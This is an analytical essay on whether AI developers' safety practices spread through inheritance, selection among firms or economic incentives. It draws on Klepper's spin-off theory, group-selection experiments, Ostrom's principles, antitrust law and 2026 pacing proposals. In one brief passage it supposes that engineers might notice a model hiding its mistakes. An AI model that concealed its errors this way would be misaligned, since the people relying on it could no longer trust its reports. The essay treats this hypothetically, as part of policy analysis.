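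The economist Steven Klepper classified 145 of the 725 firms that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966 as spin-offs, founded by people who had worked for other carmakers. Spin-offs from the leading companies tended to do better than other newcomers. Their founders may have learned good routines at those companies, but leading companies also attract talented people who might have succeeded anyway.

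Klepper and Peter Thompson later proposed that such people leave because they disagree with their managers. In an invented example, a researcher thinks a new testing method is worth $30 million to the company, while her managers think it is worth $5 million. If leaving and developing the method elsewhere would cost her less than $25 million, she leaves. Nobody has to be irrational or selfish for this to happen, since she and her managers have judged uncertain information differently.

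On this theory, an offshoot should resemble its parent in most ways, because its founders learned their work there, but differ on whatever they argued about. If they left because of safety, its safety practices should be the least likely to resemble the parent's. Founders who left over pay or product plans may keep the parent's attitude to safety because nobody thought to change it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and later offshoots

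Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about OpenAI's direction, including how to handle safety. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index (2.66 against 2.28), as Klepper and Thompson's theory predicts. But the scores come five years after the split, and hiring, revenue and new policies since then could also explain the difference.

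Safety frameworks fit poorly with the idea that practices pass from a parent company to its offshoot. Anthropic could not have inherited its framework from OpenAI, because no developer had published one in 2021. If Anthropic's account of its influence is right, the practice spread from Anthropic to OpenAI instead.

Ideas are a better candidate for inheritance. In 2019, Amanda Askell and two other OpenAI employees described competition over safety as a collective action problem. Askell later joined Anthropic, which cited the same kind of problem when it revised its policy in 2026. But the argument is standard in economics, so people at Anthropic could have made it even if nobody from OpenAI had worked there.

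The evidence about the developer left behind is just as mixed. In the earlier model of a split, half of the developer's teams were careful at first, and that share fell to 37.5% when only careful teams departed. But OpenAI adopted a framework about three years after losing Anthropic's founders, and it still has the second-highest score in the index. Nobody graded OpenAI before the split, so we do not know whether it would have done better if the founders had stayed.

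A later round of departures looks more like the model. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded a new developer, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI thus lost people who cared about this problem to developers that gave it priority. However, Leike complained publicly when he left that safety had been losing out to products, so the departures may have been as much a result of the change at OpenAI as a cause of it.

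Other offshoots do not follow a simple pattern. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, which score 2.01 and 1.32 in the index, but Mistral scores only 0.33. Elon Musk was a founder of both OpenAI and xAI, but xAI drew its early staff from several companies, so it has no single parent. The index does not cover Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, launched in 2025.

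Biologists estimate heredity from the slope of offspring's traits plotted against their parents' traits. If offshoots were faithful copies, the slope for their scores would be one. Anthropic and Mistral are the only two clear cases, and they give a slope of about 3.8 when Mistral's parents are averaged. Inheritance can't make the gap between two offshoots nearly four times the gap between their parents, so the estimate mostly shows how little we can learn about heredity from two companies.

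### Inheritance or sorting?

An economist can explain these departures without inheritance. Some researchers care more than others about testing, and they move to employers that share their priorities, as families in Tiebout's model move to towns with the schools they want. Some may accept lower pay to do so. On this reading, Anthropic is careful because careful people chose to work there, and the departures from OpenAI moved such people between companies without increasing their number.

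Selectionists can accept all of this. Sorting helps bring careful teams together, which raises Bergstrom's index of assortativity. They would add that if a practice depends entirely on the preferences of the people who brought it, it will weaken as they retire, move on or become a minority among new employees. But if it has become a routine, newcomers who never cared much about testing will learn to do it anyway.

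The two readings therefore differ most clearly when most of a developer's staff are new. Suppose a careful developer grows from 100 people to 5,000 and the new employees have ordinary views about risk. If sorting alone explains the developer's practices, they should drift towards those of other developers, whereas inherited practices should last longer than the new employees' preferences can explain. A researcher could test this by comparing teams whose original members had left with teams that had kept them, but would need personnel records that developers do not publish.

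Anthropic has tried to make its practices outlast individuals. Its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties stay the same whoever has the job, and requires the trust that helps govern Anthropic to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. An economist would call these commitment devices, and an evolutionary theorist would say they increase heredity. But the same policy shows how growth can weaken a practice. When Anthropic stopped sharing its unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff in July 2026, it said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

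## Whose benefit competition among developers selects for

A developer can keep its safety practices for years, pass them to its offshoots and still fall behind rivals that benefit from them without contributing. In the earlier example of two developers, careful teams became more common because all the benefits of their work went to colleagues at their own developer. That assumption is reasonable for tests that win business. But tests that make a disaster less likely also protect rival developers and the public.

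### How much of the benefit has to stay with the developer

As before, the first developer has 80 careful teams out of 100 and the second has 20 out of 100. Being careful lowers a team's growth by 0.1 and produces a benefit of 1. Suppose the two developers share the benefit equally. Half of all teams are careful, so every team at both developers gains 0.5. Careful teams multiply by 1.4 and careless ones by 1.5, and the careful share of the industry falls from 50% to 48.3%. The first developer ends up with 142 teams and the second with 148, because more of the first developer's teams give up growth to be careful.

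Most practices fall somewhere between these two cases. Let *s* be the fraction of the benefit that only teams at the same developer receive, and suppose that the rest is spread evenly over all teams at both. If a share *x* of teams is careful at a team's own developer and $\bar x$ in the whole industry, a careful team multiplies by

$$1 + s\,b\,x + (1-s)\,b\,\bar x - c$$

and a careless team by the same amount without the −*c*. The term with $\bar x$ is the same for every team, so it cannot help careful teams outgrow careless ones. Only the term with *s* can. On average, *x* is higher for careful teams than for careless ones, and the difference is Bergstrom's index of assortativity, *a*, which is 0.36 here. Careful teams therefore gain ground when

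$$s\,a\,b > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{c}{ab} = \frac{0.1}{0.36} \approx 0.28$$

The threshold is the same if the rest of the benefit goes to the public instead of to other AI teams.

| *s* | First developer's share of all teams (50% at the start) | Careful share of all teams (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.28 | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.1% | 51.4% |
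| 1 | 59.3% | 54.5% |

When *s* is 0.2, the more careful developer outgrows its rival, but careful teams still become less common overall because careless teams gain share within both developers. So even good evidence that careful developers grow faster would not show that their practices will spread.

If one developer were wholly careful and the other wholly careless, *a* would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.1, the lowest it can go in this model however the teams are arranged. Below that level, a careful developer grows more slowly than a careless one.

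An economist would call 1 − *s* the external share of the benefit, so much of this is familiar. The one real difference arises when a practice raises a developer's absolute success but lowers its relative success. Suppose that *s* is 0.05, and that all of the first developer's teams are careful and none of the second's are. The first developer grows by a factor of 1.425 and the second by 1.475, whereas without any careful teams both would stay the same size. A developer that wants to grow would keep the practice, since it is far better off with it. Selection would nevertheless make the practice less common, because the rival benefits without the burden of being careful and so grows slightly more. If the shared benefit went to the public instead, the practice would also leave the developer worse off in absolute terms, and the economic and selection accounts would agree.

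### Which safety practices keep their benefit

Nobody has measured *s* for real safety practices, so the following order is a judgement based on who gains from each.

| Practice | Who gains | Likely *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's reliability before selling it to a bank | The bank, which pays the developer for a better product | High |
| Preventing the theft of a model | Mainly the developer, which keeps its product from rivals | High |
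| Blocking answers that could harm a user | Users, and the developer if it would otherwise face lawsuits | Medium |
| Publishing a way to detect deception by models | Every developer that reads about it | Low |
| Disclosing an accident | Rivals, which learn what to look for, and the public | Low |
| Holding back a model that might cause a catastrophe | Everyone | Close to zero |

Security belongs near the top only up to a point. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop an ordinary thief from copying its model. Stopping the most capable state hackers costs much more, and much of the extra benefit goes to people those hackers might otherwise have attacked with the model.

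A disclosure can benefit a rival more than the developer that makes it. If OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check its own models, Anthropic learned something useful while OpenAI got the bad publicity.

Competition favors restraint least because a catastrophe would hurt careful and careless developers alike. Preventing one keeps them all in business, which gives the careful ones no advantage. But when a smaller accident happens, such as a model deleting a customer's records, the developer loses that customer, so it gets most of the benefit of preventing the accident.

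Profitable practices may still provide some protection against catastrophe. Engineers who test a model's reliability for a bank might notice that the model hides its mistakes, which could matter for much worse failures. Competition would then help preserve a useful check, but only for flaws that also matter to the bank.

### Competing firms and trusting workers

The argument so far assumes that competition between groups can promote cooperation within them, and there is evidence that it can. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, the economists Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) treated firms as the groups and examined whether people in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. They used trust as a stand-in for cooperative norms because people's answers partly reflect how others have treated them.

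The first analysis used a 2004 survey of 614 American workers. It treated an industry as more competitive if the 50 largest firms made a smaller share of its sales. For each 10-percentage-point drop in that share, the proportion of workers who were trusting was about 1.9 percentage points higher, with personal and economic characteristics held constant. Firms outside the top 50 made 87% of sales among used-car dealers but only 1.2% among makers of chocolate from cacao beans, so the estimate implies that the proportion of trusting workers differed by about 16 percentage points between those industries.

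More trusting people might choose certain industries, so the economists also looked at changes over time. From the mid-1970s, American states lifted restrictions on banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led more firms to open and close. Trust barely changed for three years after a state let in out-of-state banks, then began to rise. The estimated effect was 1.6 percentage points a year. In ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts the total at over 12 points after about a decade.

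The third set of data followed German workers in 2003, 2008 and 2013. Workers tended to become more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. Those who did not move hardly changed. Henrich reports that moving from an industry with three equal firms to one with four raised the chance of a trusting answer by about 4 percentage points. Earlier increases in trust did not predict who would move to a more competitive industry, which makes it less likely that rising trust caused the moves.

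In the final test, students in Paris played a public goods game in pairs, with a new partner in each of 19 rounds. Each player had 10 euros a round. The experimenters multiplied the pair's contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally, so a player got back 75 cents of each euro contributed. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another pair. The median contribution in the ordinary game started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. In the competitive game, it started just below 5 and stayed above 6 for most of the session. Afterwards, 67% of the competitive players gave a trusting answer, compared with 51% of the others.

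These results are good evidence that competition between groups can change how people behave inside them, but weaker evidence of selection. No pair in the laboratory closed or passed its habits to another. Competition also changed the payoffs. If everyone else contributes 10 euros, a player who also contributes 10 receives 15, while one who contributes nothing keeps only 10. Any equal level of contribution is an equilibrium in the competitive game, so an economist can explain why the players gave more without mentioning selection.

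The field data are more compatible with selection among firms. In *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), a university press release, Francois explains that employers who fail to get their workers to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who succeed. But the study did not track which firms closed or which practices their rivals copied. Managers might have encouraged teamwork simply because they feared for their own firms.

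### When losing groups disappear

The laboratory experiment in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) came closer to selection because it removed groups. In it, 168 students in Valencia played in groups of four. Each round, every student divided 50 units between a private account and a group account. Each unit in the group account paid half a unit to every member, so contributing it cost the student a net half unit and earned the group two units in total.

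The experiment had two blocks of ten rounds. Some students knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would sit out the second block, still receiving 50 units a round but unable to earn more. Other students would only learn whether their group had ranked in the bottom third. In another version, the experimenters removed the lowest-earning third of individuals, regardless of group.

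| What happened after the first block | Average contribution in the first block |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Students learned their group's ranking | 42% |
| The lowest-earning individuals sat out | 36% |
| The lowest-earning groups sat out | 92% |

The difference between the last two rows supports the idea that the level of selection matters. When individuals could lose their place, contributing lowered a student's earnings relative to others and made the student more likely to be eliminated, whereas it helped a student stay in when whole groups could lose theirs.

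But the rise to 92% happened before the experimenters had removed any group, so it must have been a response to the threat of removal. Standard theory predicts no contributions at all, because survival is worthless if everyone free-rides in the second block. The students may have expected their groups to keep cooperating, which would have made survival worth contributing for.

The surviving groups had been selected for cooperation, but it did not last. With the threat gone, their contributions fell from 85% to 28% over the second block, and by the final round Eckel and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the other students. Real firms have routines and managers that these groups lacked, so firms' cooperative habits may last longer. Still, the experiment suggests that AI developers' staff might cooperate while their company is in danger and stop soon afterwards, as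 a payoff model would predict.

### Known facts and new predictions

Such experiments are part of a longer argument about cultural group selection, the spread of norms through competition between groups. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), Richerson, Baldini and colleagues assembled evidence that people inherit norms culturally, that groups differ in their norms and that these differences affect which groups succeed.

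The psychologist Max Krasnow and the political scientist Andrew Delton replied in a commentary, "The sketch is blank", that after 30 years the theory's best evidence was that people have language, punish each other and have religion, which everyone already knew. They also thought that its supporters often mistook ordinary cultural change for group selection. Their third objection was that what looks like an adaptation of the group can be a by-product of what benefits its members. In an example they took from the biologist George C. Williams, a herd of fast deer is a fast herd, but each deer may run fast only to save itself.

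This objection applies to AI. A careful developer may outgrow its rivals even though no team has helped another, as in the earlier case where testing benefits only the team that does it.

The study of competition and trust partly answers the complaint about predictions, because it used the theory to predict a pattern and then found that pattern in data. But workers may cooperate because their managers reward them for it, so the pattern could still be a by-product.

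Other commentators questioned whether people pass on cooperation. Shakti Lamba ran public goods games in 14 populations of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India, and found little sign that players copied cooperative behaviour. They were less likely to copy it when it cost more. A team of philosophers led by Carlos Santana pointed out that groups often copy only part of what a successful group does. Mayan communities, for example, adopted the Spanish worship of saints but made the saints local figures and did not take on the wider common identity that had helped Spain. An AI developer that copies another's safety framework could likewise copy only part of it.

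In a later review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that cultural groups compete but finds that people seem to evaluate their norms and reshape them for their own purposes, rather than just adopt them. This seems at least as true of executives who rewrite safety policies.

### Loyalty to a developer

Even if all these criticisms failed, the experiments would still be about a kind of cooperation that does little for outsiders. In Valencia, everything a student gave went to the student's own group. In Paris, a pair that gave more than its opponents also made them lose their pool. Neither experiment included anyone outside the groups who could benefit. An experiment closer to AI safety would divide part of each contribution equally among all groups and measure whether players still gave as much when that part grew.

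At a developer that is afraid of failing, the most cooperative thing an engineer can do for colleagues may be to work all weekend so that a model comes out on Monday. A researcher who asks for another month of tests, because the model might help a stranger build a weapon, makes things harder for all her colleagues without benefiting most of them. They might well see her as selfish. If competition strengthens the norm that staff should put the company first, it could make her request harder to raise.

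The trust data give some reason to be more hopeful. The survey question is about people in general, not colleagues, and in the Paris game generous opponents raised players' trust as much as generous partners did. People who learn to cooperate at work may therefore think better of strangers too. But the data measure only trust, and people who trust strangers may still be unwilling to give up sales to protect them.

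### Williams' rule and the lack of rival worlds

In 1966, Williams argued that traits which exist for the good of a group can evolve only through selection between groups. David Sloan Wilson, writing for ProSocial World, an organisation that applies evolutionary ideas to social problems, extends this to any number of levels. His version, which he calls Williams' rule, is that adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. Williams also believed that selection between groups was almost always weak, but Wilson rejects this.

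Wilson illustrates the rule with experiments on hens by the animal breeder William Muir. In one, Muir bred from the best layer in each group. She was usually the biggest bully, and after five generations the hens were attacking and killing each other and laying far fewer eggs. In the other, he bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, and egg production rose 160% over five generations.

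Competition among AI developers is like choosing the best groups, so it could favour developers whose teams help each other. But Muir did not reward groups for helping the rest of the farm, and the market does not usually reward developers for making the world safer. Wilson makes the same point with a Monopoly tournament in which teams compete to build the most houses and hotels. Players have every reason to cooperate with their teammates but no reason to help other teams.

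By this rule, safety for the whole world would need selection among worlds. In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue that cultural group selection could produce good environmental management of a whole planet if it acted among societies that each controlled their own planet, but "we have only one patch". The problem is worse for catastrophic risk from AI, because if a disaster destroyed every developer, no careful survivors would be left to spread their practices.

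Selection among countries might partly substitute for selection among worlds when harms stay inside national borders. A country whose hospitals use unreliable AI could do worse than its neighbours, which might then avoid its mistakes. But Waring and colleagues count only about 200 nations, compared with an estimated 300 million companies. They think nations last around 250 years on average, and companies less than 20. They expect companies to adapt much faster than governments and to favour acquiring resources even when this harms others.

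Global safety is still possible under Williams' rule. Waring and colleagues note that countries have already agreed on measures such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and that people have foresight, which the evolutionary models leave out. But the rule implies that people would have to create such measures deliberately, because competition will not produce them. An economist who knew that most of the benefit was external would reach the same conclusion. So the relabelling view is largely right about what to expect on catastrophic risk, although Williams' rule also explains why making developers' practices more heritable, or competition between them fiercer, would not solve the problem.

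### Careful developers with careful rivals

Even when a developer keeps all the benefit of its care, competition can fail to spread care if careful developers compete mainly with each other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* models this with groups arranged in a ring. At each step, an individual may replace another in the same group, a group may copy itself and replace another group, or two individuals from neighbouring groups may swap places. Cooperators do worse within their group, but cooperative groups are more likely to copy themselves.

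Let $r_0$ measure how much more alike two members of the same group are than two people chosen at random from the population, and let $r_1$ measure the same for members of neighbouring groups. Suppose that selection is weak and that each person is as likely to lose his or her place to an individual as to a whole group. If a group can replace any other group, cooperation spreads when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-r_0}{r_0}$$

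If it can replace only its neighbours (or, occasionally, itself), the condition becomes

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-r_0}{\frac{m-1}{m}\,(r_0-r_1)}$$

With invented values of ten groups, $r_0$ = 0.4 and $r_1$ = 0.2, the benefit has to be 1.5 times the cost in the first case and 3.3 times in the second. A cooperative group has less of an advantage when its neighbours are cooperative too, because they are harder to beat and replacing them adds little cooperation to the population. In the model, $r_0$ tends to be higher when competition is local, which offsets part of the difference between the two cases.

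With two or three groups, the two conditions are the same, because every group is next to every other. The effect may also be small among the leading AI developers, which share many customers, but it could matter more if the market divided. Suppose four careful developers sell to hospitals and four careless ones sell chatbots for entertainment. A careful developer that grows will mostly take hospitals from other careful developers, so the industry will be no more careful than before. Customers who demand safety can maintain a practice in their own part of the market without helping it spread.

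### Do more developers help or harm?

Some models of group selection suggest that care is easier to sustain when there are more, smaller developers, whereas in most race models more competitors increase the danger. These results are compatible once one accounts for who benefits from the care.

Suppose 100 teams are divided equally among developers, and each careful team produces a benefit ten times its cost. If the benefit stays inside the developer, having more developers makes it easier for selection between them to outweigh free-riding within them. If everyone shares the benefit, having more developers means each one gets a smaller share of the benefit its own teams produce.

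| Number of developers | How many times its cost the retained benefit must be for care to spread | Value of *s* this requires | A developer's own share of a benefit that all share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 0.73 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 5% |

The second column comes from Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups, with the correction for small numbers, and the third is the second divided by ten. As before, only the direction of these figures is useful. The last column does not depend on an evolutionary model. When all the developers share the benefit equally, one that pays for care gets back twice what it spent if there are five developers, exactly what it spent if there are ten, and half if there are twenty.

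Having more developers should therefore strengthen practices near the top of the earlier list, such as testing for reliability, and weaken those near the bottom, such as holding back a dangerous model. The race models are about practices at the bottom. They also include a risk that the table leaves out, which is that when there are more developers, one that waits has more rivals who might win in the meantime.

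Even the gain for practices at the top is limited. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, adding groups of the same size raises cooperation, but by less each time. The improvement is roughly proportional to (*M* − 1)/*M*, where *M* is the number of groups. This is 0.5 for two groups, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few groups.

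The German workers' move from three competing firms to four also concerns this kind of cooperation, so it provides little evidence about restraint. If a fifth developer of equal size joined four others, each might work harder to make its product reliable for customers. But each original developer's share of the benefit from preventing a shared disaster would fall from 25% to 20%.

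## Whether the framings recommend different policies

With five developers of equal size, one that holds back a dangerous model gets only about a fifth of the benefit, so it will usually need an outside incentive to do so. Economists have five standard ways to provide one, and the eight-week delay from the opening example illustrates each. Waiting would cost that developer $200 million in sales but save it only $40 million of the $400 million in expected damage, leaving it $160 million worse off.

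### Five economic remedies

Courts could close the gap by making the developer pay for more than half of any damage. A tax of more than $160 million on releasing early would have the same effect. Victims would not have to prove who harmed them, but an official would have to estimate the risk beforehand. A regulator could avoid that estimate by forbidding the release until the developer has finished the tests, but this works only if the regulator knows which tests matter.

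Bargaining does not require an official. Everyone else would gain $360 million from the delay, so they could pay the developer $200 million to wait and both sides would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people reach such deals when bargaining is easy. Here, millions of strangers would have to bargain, each hoping that the others will pay. Developers can more easily bargain with each other, and a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them to negotiate a joint "pacing framework" that third parties could verify. The letter did not present this as a substitute for laws.

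The last remedy is to subsidise safety research. If that research cut the tests from eight weeks to one, the delay would cost the developer about $25 million. This is less than the $40 million it saves by testing, so it would test without any pressure.

### Selection and Ostrom's principles

A selectionist would try to change both terms of the Price equation. Within a developer, that means stopping teams from gaining at their colleagues' expense, for example by letting people whose budgets don't depend on a model's release decide whether to release it. Between developers, it means preserving differences in how they work and helping the better practices spread.

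The most detailed advice of this kind comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found eight features in the ones that lasted:

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users
2. Rules that suit local conditions
3. A say in the rules for the people they affect
4. Monitors who answer to the users
5. Penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence
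6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
7. Outside authorities that respect the users' right to govern themselves
8. Several layers of organisation when the resource is part of a larger system

Ostrom got this list by comparing cases. Van den Bergh and Gowdy noted in 2009 that research on such communities had not yet used group selection. In 2013 David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox argued that the principles follow from evolutionary theory and apply to many other kinds of group. Selection theory may therefore explain why the principles work, but Ostrom found them without it.

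Harré applies the fifth principle to a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players spends fewer years in jail by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation costs each player one year and mutual betrayal two. A lone betrayer goes free while the other player serves three. Harré adds a penalty of λ*k* years for betrayal, where *k* is the number of betrayals on a player's record and λ is the severity. Betrayal stops paying once

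$$\lambda k > 1$$

At a severity of 0.4, a player does better by cooperating after three betrayals. An economist would call this a fine for repeat offenders. The calculation uses only payoffs and doesn't involve any group growing, failing or splitting.

Selection enters the model later, when organisations with more successful rules become more common. Harré measures a rule's success by how well the people and AI agents in the organisation do under it, minus the cost of enforcing it. The formula omits harm to outsiders, so a rule that helps the company and costs less to enforce could displace one that protects the public.

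Ostrom's list is still a useful check on real agreements. The White House accord that Mascellino describes has six named signatories and provides for audits, so it partly meets the first and fourth principles. It does worse on penalties. Two months after the companies signed it, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, saw "no real enforcement". An economist would have found the same fault, since companies have little reason to keep a costly promise without a penalty for breaking it.

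### Mergers, closures and departures

Suppose the two developers, one with 80 careful teams out of 100 and the other with 20, want to merge. If they stay separate and each keeps the benefit of its own testing, the share of teams that are careful rises from 50% to 54.5% overall. If they merge and all 200 teams share the benefit, it falls to 48.3%, because careful teams no longer have mostly careful colleagues. A selectionist therefore has a reason to oppose the merger, unless the merged company's managers can see what testing is worth and order every team to do it.

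In the race models, however, mergers encourage restraint about catastrophic risks. In Gan's model, a developer requires a 10.6% reduction in hazard to delay by a month when there are four developers, but only 8.3% when there are three. An economist also has to consider that a merger can raise prices and concentrate power. So neither framing gives a general answer on mergers, and much depends on whether the safety practice benefits the developer or everyone.

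In selection theory, it matters whose practices survive a merger, as well as how many competitors remain. If a careless company buys a careful one and replaces its procedures, the industry loses those procedures as well as a competitor. Antitrust officials already look out for mergers that would remove a "maverick", a firm that disrupts a market where rivals compete little, usually by cutting prices. They could also look out for mergers that would remove an unusually safe firm.

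The same reasoning applies when a developer closes or its staff leave. A government could let departing employees take safety methods with them despite confidentiality agreements. An economist would probably support this because the knowledge benefits others. But if a testing routine depends on several people who have learned to work together, it would also help to keep the team intact, perhaps by favouring a buyer that promises to do so. Someone thinking only about externalities could easily miss this measure, though a reader of Nelson and Winter on routines might think of it. Nobody has tested whether it would work for AI developers.

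### Permission to cooperate on safety

OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Keeping that promise would have some of the effects of a merger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that it might also break American antitrust law, because two competitors would be agreeing to supply less.

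Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. The last column adds how each would affect the differences that selection depends on.

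| How developers pause | Antitrust risk | Differences in when developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Little, since there is no agreement | Remain |
| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, since courts may treat it as a limit on output | Mostly disappear |
| They hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help | Mostly disappear |
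| A law requires it | None | Mostly disappear |

Felstead thinks that most other cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing accident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but fear of a challenge can still deter companies from cooperating. An existing law guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and lets them limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple it. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also favours a draft law that would exempt sharing information about frontier models' risks.

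In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built the complaint from public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than this dispute suggests.

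An economist can support a joint pause because it addresses an externality, or oppose it because it restricts output as a cartel would. A selectionist faces a similar conflict. If each developer is a group, competition between developers can reward good practices, and a common rule weakens that competition. But if developers are members of a larger group, the industry, their competition is the kind of advantage-seeking a selectionist would want to suppress. Choosing between these views requires knowing who gains from the practice, which is what economists ask about externalities.

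Both approaches support sharing information, which lets good practices spread while leaving developers free to differ. Antitrust policy has also valued variety, without drawing on biology. Until officials withdrew them in December 2024, federal guidelines generally treated a joint research project as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three independent projects could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that this rule would help frontier developers, presumably because there are so few of them.

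### When a subsidy ends

Suppose a government pays developers for careful testing for three years and then stops. In the earlier table of payoffs, two careful companies get 10 each and two hurried ones get 4 each. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the careful one gets nothing. A subsidy of 5 for being careful makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Once both are careful, the government can stop paying, because a company that then hurried would get 8 instead of 10. If a company that hurries alone gets 12 instead of 8, the same subsidy still makes both companies careful, but they go back to hurrying when it ends.

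A temporary subsidy for testing can have a permanent effect if there are two stable outcomes, and economists can predict this without a theory of selection. They disagree with selectionists only if they mistake an assurance problem for a free-rider problem. Inherited routines could slow the decline in testing after the subsidy ends, but they would not by themselves make testing permanent.

The framings can differ more on where the money should go. Suppose two developers each have 100 teams, 40 of which do careful testing. Testing sustains itself at a developer once more than half of its teams do it, and the government can pay for 15 more teams to test. If it divides the money, both developers stay below half and testing dies out at both when the subsidy ends. If it spends everything on one, that developer reaches 55% and goes on to 100%. An economist who saw testing only as a benefit to the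 industry would pay whichever teams could do it most cheaply and might spread the money too thinly, while one who knew about the tipping point would concentrate it on one developer.

A subsidy can also make things worse. Van den Bergh and Gowdy discuss evidence that payments can crowd out norms, especially where people deal with each other briefly and anonymously. Engineers who tested because they thought it was right might come to see testing as a service that someone should pay for. Neither a simple payoff table nor the basic group selection models would predict this.

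### A uniform rule or varied experiments

Van den Bergh and Gowdy suggest that groups sharing a resource can try different rules, with the most successful rules spreading to other groups. They add that outside rules and monitoring can destabilise existing cooperation, particularly when the monitoring is poor. This seems to favour letting each AI developer find its own way to be safe.

But experiments take time. Suppose that five developers of equal size fully test 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their releases, and that a developer that tests everything grows 10 percentage points a year faster than one that tests nothing. The between-developer term in the Price equation is then 0.1 times the variance in the share of releases tested, which is 0.08, so selection raises the average share by 0.8 percentage points a year. A law that required every developer to test at least half of its releases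 would raise the average from 50% to 62% at once. At its initial rate, selection would take 15 years to do the same, even if testing never declined inside any developer.

The law would remove about two-thirds of the variance, but two developers would still exceed the minimum and others could learn from them. A rule that fixed testing at 62% for every developer would remove all the variance. A selectionist should therefore prefer a minimum to a fixed standard, and an economist who wants companies to discover better methods would agree. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the national rules under discussion in the United States as a floor, not a ceiling.

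Experiments are also useful only if people can see and survive the failures. One developer can try a new way of checking a hospital product, and its rivals can learn from the result. But if it goes without protection against a catastrophe, it exposes everyone else to the risk.

### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the general pace of development. The limit on AI improving AI would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that the government might also get the power to block training or releases. Amodei had argued in June for binding rules like those for aircraft.

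Amodei thinks competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. A selectionist would call this imitation between developers, while an economist would say the practice is part of what the job offers. Either way, the process works only for practices that recruits know and care about. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence.

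Competition is less likely to bring about the proposed wait. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. An economist would expect a company to accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, because it would then lose less by waiting. A selectionist would expect a company that waited alone to lose ground to those that didn't. Both would prefer a law to a voluntary wait if they thought the danger was serious enough. Both would also support risk assessments and outside tests, because customers and courts can't reward, and rivals can't copy, a practice they know nothing about.

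### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the rules impose fixed costs, which big developers can afford but which don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 40% at one earning $50 million.

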